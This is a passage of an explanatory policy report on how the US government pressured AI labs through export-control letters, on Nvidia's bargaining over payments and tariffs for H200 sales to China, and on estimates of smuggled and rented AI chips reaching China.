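The day after the task force's first meeting, Michael told the news site The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. According to Stan, he compared the controls to past limits on encryption exports and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes this as a vow to use such tools on companies that don't cooperate with the government.

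The threat works because refusing can hurt a developer much more than agreeing. A company that refuses to delay a model may receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic, have to withdraw the model within hours and then need the Commerce Department's consent to restore it. A 30-day wait before release does less harm, because the company can plan for it and no customer depends on the model yet. The company may therefore agree even if it thinks a letter would be unlawful. The threat has little force once a company has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

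The cases from 2026 fit this explanation only in part.

| Case | What officials wanted | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft and xAI, May | Testing before release | Agreed | CAISI to lead the testing |
| Technology leaders, May | An order with a 90-day voluntary review | Reportedly lobbied the president | Delay, then a 30-day review |
| Anthropic, spring | No Mythos access for a telecoms company | Cut it off; accounts differ on whether a threat came first | No order at that point |
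| Anthropic, June | Withdrawal of Fable | Kept it running and argued | Export-control letter the same day |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Limited access and screened users | Agreed | No export-control letter |

The three companies that agreed in May did so before any developer had lost a model to an export-control letter, so fear of such a letter can't be the main reason, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had already shown that a refusal could have consequences. Companies also gain from official testing, because government experts may find dangerous flaws that the developer missed, and a developer that wants government customers benefits from good relations.

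Technology companies also put pressure on the government. In May, lobbying by technology leaders with access to the president appears to have weakened a policy before he signed it. Anthropic had much less influence in June, when it was arguing alone, over the phone and under a deadline.

Anthropic's is the only clear refusal on the list, so there is no way to estimate how often a refusal would lead to an order. Officials have described that case as both a punishment for non-cooperation and a response to danger. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Michael told The Information that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model. Other developers will remember that timeline, although Anthropic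 says the letter came more than four hours after officials first set a deadline. Both accounts can be right only if Michael was counting from a later refusal.

Michael's statement could also cause legal trouble for the government. BIS justified the June letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, not by the developer's attitude. If BIS sent a similar letter mainly to enforce cooperation, the company could quote Michael as evidence that officials had exceeded their authority under the statute. The government would answer that a refusal can itself be relevant to security, because officials can't rule out a danger in a model they haven't tested. That answer is convincing when a company refuses testing, but much less so when it has allowed the tests and disagrees about the results.

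### Proposals for fixed rules

Anthropic wants Congress to replace this bargaining with a process set by law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but wants independent assessment and protection against political favouritism. Such a law would require officials to make technical findings about a particular model before blocking it, and to hold every developer to the same standard.

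In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with some of these features. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

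The House had its own bipartisan draft, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass in the last weeks of 2026 will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

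Michael is sceptical of companies that ask for regulation. He said they are asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals don't do it first. He describes the incentive fairly, but this is a weak objection to the policy, because a developer that holds back alone loses customers to one that doesn't. A company that sincerely worries about its models therefore has a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

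A more serious objection is that a law requiring notice, technical findings and a hearing could take months to produce a decision, while attackers might exploit a newly released model within hours. Michael said the president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

Congress could answer much of this objection by letting officials act first and justify their decision soon afterwards. One of the supply-chain statutes already allows this in urgent cases. But when the Pentagon used it against Anthropic, the company waited about three months for a decision on reconsideration, which is a long time in the life of a frontier model. A release law would need a short deadline, after which an order would lapse unless officials had published findings that a judge could review.

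The June dispute suggests that a week or two might be enough for the technical part. Anthropic quickly tested whether other models could find the same software flaws as Fable, and an independent laboratory could have repeated those tests while a temporary order was in force. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the same department that issues export-control letters, so a developer might reasonably want someone else to check its findings.

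Emergency orders don't work for open-weight models, because copies spread as soon as the developer publishes the weights. If Congress wants the power to stop a dangerous one, it will have to require testing before release, the kind of mandatory preclearance that Trump disclaimed in June.

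## What must a US chipmaker give to sell to China?

To sell China a chip like Nvidia's H200, an American company must pay the US government a 25% tariff, serve American customers first, and limit its sales of that chip in China to half its US sales. President Trump settled on 25% after haggling with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia paid nothing under an earlier deal for 15% of the revenue from a weaker chip, because its top lawyer could find no law that required it to pay.

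### The 15% that Nvidia never paid

In April 2025, BIS sent "is informed" letters that stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China and AMD from selling the MI308. It let both companies resume sales in July. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* says this followed intense lobbying by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who had recently held meetings at the White House and in Beijing.

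In August, Trump said he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's H20 revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). AMD agreed to give the same share of its own sales. Trump said he was giving Nvidia "a release" and wanted something for the country in return.

He also called the H20 obsolete, which makes the payment hard to defend as a security measure. BIS had little reason to stop the chip in April if it was too old to matter, and if it did matter, a payment to the Treasury wouldn't make it any less useful to the Chinese military.

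Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees under oath on 2 December 2026 that he had rejected the charge. He said the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" of being paid, and he had answered that "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) also reports his statement that Nvidia paid nothing on the few H20s it shipped. Officials could refuse to license the chips, but they had no obvious way to collect payment once they had allowed some to ship.

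### Two legal objections

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars the government from charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Thea Kendler, a former BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that this made the legal authority for the payments "murky", even if they were side deals outside the licensing process. The government could argue that Nvidia would be paying for the sale and not for the application, but the two are hard to separate because Trump publicly described the money as the price of his permission.

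The Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because it provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Courts let the government charge exporters for services they use, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo, which is a poor guide to how much a shipper uses a harbour. A 15% share of revenue also depends on value, and the rate is 120 times the harbour charge's 0.125%.

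The tax historian Joseph Thorndike told Tax Notes he doubted that the payment was voluntary, because the company's only alternative was to give up the sale. The government might still call the payment voluntary.

Peter Harrell, a former White House official, pointed out on Connecticut Public (2025) that a court might never hear a challenge to the deal, because the companies with the clearest reason to sue had just agreed to it. Teter's refusal avoided this problem, because the government would have had to take action against Nvidia and name a law that entitled the government to the money.

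### How 50% became 25%

Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. He met Trump at the White House on 3 December, and five days later Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), Teter recalled that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from these sales.

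Huang described the bargaining to the House committees on 1 December 2026. Trump "started at 50 percent", Huang suggested 15%, and Trump then decided on 25%, which Huang accepted. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Huang as calling the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us".

Teter gave a different account, in which Trump asked what would happen to Nvidia's business at 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, and Huang told him that 25% would make the sales unviable (AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026)). According to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), the transcript shows that Teter also rejected a lawmaker's claim that the president had "personally negotiated" with Huang.

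The two accounts mostly fit together, since Huang could have warned against 25% and then accepted it. Teter has a legal reason to avoid the word "negotiated", because a company that bargains over the price of a licence looks as if it is buying one. But an opening demand, a counter-offer and a figure in between are a negotiation in the ordinary sense.

Huang also told the committees that Nvidia would pay such a charge if the government enacted it properly and applied it to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The tariff came closer to meeting both conditions than the 15% deal had.

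| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's opening demand | 20% | 50% |
| Huang's figure | 15% | 15% |
| Outcome | 15% of revenue | 25% tariff |
| How the government collects | Direct payment by the company | Customs duty when the chip enters the United States |

### A tariff on chips that are passing through

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A chip shipped directly from there to a Chinese buyer would never enter the United States, so the US government couldn't charge an import tariff on it.

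In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security offered case-by-case review for chips exported to China from the United States, provided a laboratory there tested them first. It kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else. That month, Trump also used section 232, the national-security tariff law, to put a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and certain other advanced chips. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, pay the tariff, have them tested and then send them back across the Pacific.

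BIS's rule doesn't mention payment. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports an explanation from Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had heard Teter testify. Meeks said the administration devised the tariff after Teter warned that a direct payment lacked a legal basis.

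In principle, the tariff avoids both legal objections. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and a customs duty isn't a fee for considering a licence. The tariff also applies to AMD and anyone else who imports the same chips, so it looks less like a private bargain.

But a court might judge the tariff by its effect rather than its form. Trump exempted chips meant for American data centres, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will soon be exported, and the government itself created the need to import them. Companies can also usually reclaim the duty on goods they import and then re-export, a refund called drawback. The tariff raises money from these sales only if that refund isn't available, in which case it works much like a tax on exports.

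Section 232 is an awkward fit too, because an H200 poses no obvious threat during a few days in an American laboratory. The government could answer that a president may use tariffs to shape the whole chip supply chain, and courts have usually given presidents broad discretion under this statute. Someone would still have to bring a challenge, and the export clause looks like the better ground for it.

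### The other conditions in the January rule

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20, and AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900. BIS chose a threshold that chips already on sale could meet, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under an earlier threshold.

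The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, not just the model it exports. It must also show that it isn't diverting factory capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. Taken strictly, these requirements could block nearly every sale during a shortage. But BIS allows for "normal lead times", so a long wait that is usual in the industry may not count as a delay.

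Congress had considered writing a similar priority into law. The GAIN AI Act, which senators added to their version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have made chipmakers give American buyers first refusal before selling advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia lobbied against the act, arguing that the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and Congress left it out of the final bill that December. BIS adopted much of the same idea a month later. Nvidia probably finds this version easier to accept, because BIS can relax a licence condition without a vote in Congress.

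For each chip model, the rule also caps the total computing power a company can send to China at 50% of what it has shipped to American customers. Within a single model, this is the same as counting chips. To export 580,000 H200s to China, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.16 million in the United States. The count starts when the model first went on sale, so an older chip can have a large Chinese allowance even after American buyers have moved on to better chips.

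Several conditions concern the buyer. The chips can't go to military or military-intelligence users, and the buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud company that receives the chips must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a company with a large cloud business, such as Alibaba, from publishing the weights of models it trained on the chips.

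The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It checks a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. The test does not show where the chips end up. Teter said he wasn't aware of any reviews inside China to confirm that authorised customers were using the H200s delivered there.

Nvidia also helped to write the licence terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Teter to help work out a single set of conditions. Teter sent a draft to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, collected their edits and passed them to the government. He told the committees that detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. The government had good reason to consult the buyers, since they won't buy on terms they can't meet, but it relied on Nvidia to report which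 security conditions they would accept, and Nvidia earned money only if they accepted.

### What the government's share comes to

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the H200. At an assumed $30,000, a 25% share would be $7,500 a chip.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 of the approved chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. That designation doesn't by itself prevent BIS from granting a licence.

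Very few of these chips had shipped when the government compiled its records, which marked them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late August Nvidia had sent its first H200s but was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in one quarter before stopping shipments, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November. Beijing also controls which chips its companies may import, so an American licence doesn't guarantee a sale.

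| | Sales value | 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| One H200 at an assumed $30,000 | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| 580,000 licensed H200s at the same price | $17.4 billion | $4.35 billion |
| Hopper chips sold to China in one quarter | $2.4 billion | $600 million |

The actual tariff revenue is probably lower, because customs officials charge the tariff on a chip's declared import value, which can be less than the Chinese customer pays. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or about one in seven of the H200s BIS licensed. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

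### Should the United States sell at all?

Huang argues that a ban protects Huawei from competition and gives it a large home market to improve in. If Chinese companies keep buying American chips, they will keep depending on American technology. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that some members of the Trump administration support this view. Nvidia has an obvious interest in it, as Huang puts the market the company has left behind at about $100 billion a year. He told the House committees that selling China the newer Blackwell chips would be good for America too, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

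Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes the opposite view, that the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest as well. 580,000 H200s would give Chinese developers a lot of computing power. Running together at full speed, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule, in about two days, though real training runs are slower and no single company was going to get all of them.

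Huang's argument also depends on a steady supply. Engineers choosing which chips to write software for want to know that they can still buy more in three years. Under the January rule, Chinese buyers wait behind American ones, can get only a limited number of chips and may lose access if BIS changes its policy. They therefore have good reason to keep working with Huawei while they buy what Nvidia can send. The United States could give China computing power without gaining much of the dependence that Huang promises.

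The payment raises a separate objection. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, told Fortune (2025) that it signals American security principles are "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that it gives the government an incentive to grant licences. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said officials had shifted from judging each sale on security grounds to treating it largely as a commercial transaction.

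A charge might reduce sales that are only slightly worth allowing, because it makes each chip more expensive for the Chinese buyer or less profitable for Nvidia. But the 25% rate came from haggling, and nobody has tied it to an estimate of the harm. The revenue is too small to tempt a government that spends trillions of dollars a year. The precedent is more likely to do damage, because the next company or country that faces a control will reasonably ask what it would cost to lift it.

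### What Nvidia kept and lost

Nvidia lost most of its control over its sales to Chinese customers. The US government decides which of them it can supply, how many chips they get, which customers are served before them and what route the chips take.

Nvidia remained freer to argue its case. Huang could argue with the president in person over the rate, and Teter could refuse the 15% and still help draft the next terms. Anthropic had no comparable access in June, when it was given 90 minutes to withdraw its models. Huang has also kept campaigning publicly for more sales, even at the height of a scandal.

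That scandal led the government to become more involved in the company. Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, partly because of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American officials were investigating for possible chip smuggling. While he was away, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. The board reinstated him eleven days after he left, at Trump's urging, according to ABC News. Sharpe Research found no sign in the testimony that Nvidia gave anything in exchange, though Teter said he had stayed out of the process.

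White House lawyers also contacted Huang's and Teter's legal teams before the two men testified. The White House lawyers urged Huang to consider how his answers might affect national security, but his lawyer said they hadn't told him to withhold anything. Teter said the message to his lawyers hadn't limited his answers.

Trump said in early December that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. Officials reportedly considered the idea serious, although he hadn't yet raised it with the company. As a shareholder, the government would profit from approving chip exports to China even if a court struck down the tariff.

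## How much restricted computing power reaches China, and has denial slowed its AI?

China has far less computing power than the United States, partly because of the chip controls. But smugglers have brought in several hundred thousand restricted chips, perhaps more than a million, and Chinese companies have legally rented others abroad. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones, and nobody has worked out how much of that gap the controls cause.

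### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

Smuggling usually starts when a company in a friendly country orders servers as if for its own data centre, and brokers then send them on to China. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a company that couldn't have stored or used them all, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the AI research group Epoch AI. China doesn't ban the sale of these chips, so the smugglers' customers can buy them fairly openly.

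A Chinese company can also buy through a subsidiary abroad. Such purchases have required a licence since November 2023, but a seller may not know who ultimately owns the buyer.

Chinese developers who rent chips abroad need to move only their data and the finished model across a border. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia servers there and take them home. Their company had earlier rented through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*.

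Most customers can connect to chips over a network. Under opinions on cloud computing that BIS began issuing in 2009, a data centre could rent a chip to a company that couldn't legally have bought it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so researchers infer the total from the black market, court cases and trade records.

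Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 black-market listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. This implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, the chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

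To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. The total was about 280,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts each chip into the number of H100s with the same processing speed. Almost 90% came from two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, reaching an estimate of about 530,000.

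It then estimated sales inside China by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the likely number of chips each sold, and got about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The main weakness of these estimates is uncertainty about how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The estimates also aren't fully independent of one another. Epoch AI borrowed its method for counting dealers from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

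### Reading the trade statistics

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade figures rarely match.

In *No Red Flags*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The firm explains that China lists the country where a server was made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships the server to. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

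For the same reason, the 75-fold gap is weak evidence of smuggling. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which produce the same mismatch when they travel through a third country. Licensed H200s, which travel through the United States, could also add to the gap.

The prices are better evidence. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. An ordinary server costs a small fraction of that, but one with eight of Nvidia's best chips could plausibly cost that much. Nanos and colleagues valued this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

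### How many chips is 1.5 gigawatts?

SemiAnalysis also has a larger estimate, based on its own tracking of where AI chips go. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips that complied with the controls, such as the H20.

Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the number of chips depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the figure into as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt each. A recent processor alone uses about that much, but a data centre must also power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

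| Assumption | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent processor alone | 1 kW | 1.5 million | Depends on the chip |
| H100, including its share of the data centre | 1.4 kW | About 1.1 million | About 1.1 million |
| B200, including its share of the data centre | 2 kW | 750,000 | About 1.9 million |

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell line and counts as about 2.5 H100s. The mix probably includes both kinds of chip, so a reasonable estimate for 1.5 gigawatts is about a million chips.

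This is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips, but the two may not conflict. Epoch AI's estimate runs only to the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026, after a year in which its own trade data suggest smuggling was very heavy.

Still, public records support only part of the SemiAnalysis figure. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with eight chips each, or 220,000 chips, which would use about 0.44 gigawatts. The rest of the figure depends on shipments in earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to its subscribers. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. If they are right, stricter controls on Southeast Asia will miss much of the supply.

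### The Megaspeed case

The company Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from legal rental. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and was reportedly the largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed built data centres across the region and sold their computing power to large Chinese technology companies. That business was legal as long as the chips stayed outside China and Megaspeed wasn't secretly a Chinese company.

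C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners were hard to identify and might have ties to China. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at another data centre. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the former Megaspeed executive involved in Jensen Huang's resignation helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Nvidia had earlier claimed that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", but this became much harder to defend after its own count came up 50,000 chips short.

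### The May guidance and the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed foreign subsidiaries first. In May 2026 it restated that sellers need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", and did not restrict the rental business.

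The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went much further. BIS required a licence to ship or transfer a chip when the supplier knows that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to such a company's foreign subsidiary. A data centre that starts serving these customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. BIS didn't declare that renting out a chip is itself an export.

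Morrison Foerster explains that computing power is "significant" when the chips serving these customers have a combined processing score above 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s, or roughly 330 B200s. At full speed, 760 H200s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule. That many chips would be enough for research and for running a modest service, but not for training a frontier model.

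When BIS applies this limit, it counts data centres that work together over a network as one. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. This would be a reasonable way to run a finished model for many users, but a poor way to train a large one, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. This could be a large gap in the controls, because some of China's biggest AI developers also run shopping and video services and can use the same chips for both. An operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell which of the two its customer is using them for.

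The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it can't use the exemption to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

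Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying new chips. BIS will judge applications case by case, so some may succeed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and an operator that relied on BIS's old opinions would have a good argument that it had done nothing wrong.

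The rule also resulted from a dispute inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS normally drafts such rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took the announcement as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

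### First effects, and the case for allowing rentals

The industry reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues, relaying other reports, write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators that rented to Chinese companies now want to get rid of their Nvidia chips, and lenders have paused financing for related projects. These reports suggest the rule is already reducing supply, though some of the disruption may end once companies learn how to get licences.

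Patel and colleagues think the United States was better off letting Chinese developers rent computing power. American companies earned money, and American officials could watch what the developers were doing and cut off their access almost instantly. Chinese companies also had slightly less reason to switch to domestic chips.

Being able to cut off access is an advantage over selling the chips, but it loses most of its value once a developer has trained a model, because the developer can download the weights and run them elsewhere. Monitoring also requires the data centre to know what its customers are doing and report it, which few data centres were obliged to do before November.

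Congress is considering three bills that would address different gaps:

- **Remote Access Security Act:** Explicit power over remote use would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule and could extend it to data centres inside the United States, which Chinese companies can still build and use from abroad. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.
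- **Chip Security Act:** Exported chips would need a way to verify their location, so a seller could notice when a server supposedly in Malaysia was in China.
- **MATCH Act:** Allied countries would face pressure to adopt American limits on selling China the equipment to make its own chips. Patel and colleagues prefer this approach to restricting rentals.

### How far behind is China in computing power?

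Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Its separate work on smuggling implies a similar share for China. If the smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, China would have had about 2 million, or 9% of the world's total.

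These figures show where the chips are located, but Chinese customers can also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies around the world could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of those, they would have the use of 900,000, almost 1.5 times the total in China. The tenth is only an illustration, but it shows that renting could matter more than smuggling.

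Chinese factories can't make up the difference soon. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result by a different method. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate and 4 million in 2027, its output relative to Nvidia's would fall from 5% to 2%.

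The largest data centres differ by a similar amount. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that the software for Chinese chips is less reliable and poorly documented, so developers will probably keep choosing Western chips when they can get them.

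Smuggling helps individual Chinese companies more than it narrows China's gap with the United States. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents roughly matched the computing power that the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025. But many buyers got only a few hundred chips at a time, and a developer can't train a frontier model on chips that belong to dozens of other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concludes that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American cloud companies. China also has to keep getting more chips just to maintain its share, because, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months.

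### Are the controls causing the shortage?

Chinese buyers pay about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers, according to Epoch AI. This premium is good evidence that the controls restrict supply, because buyers would not pay it if legal chips were easy to get.

Chinese developers also complain of a shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. Developers have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage is an excuse for being behind, but these complaints are more believable because both men were describing a weakness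 in their own companies.

Still, China would probably have less computing power than the United States even without controls. Its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they have less money for chips. The controls may cause some of that difference, because a company short of chips can't serve as many paying customers. China's government has also discouraged its companies from buying some American chips that the US government was willing to let them buy.

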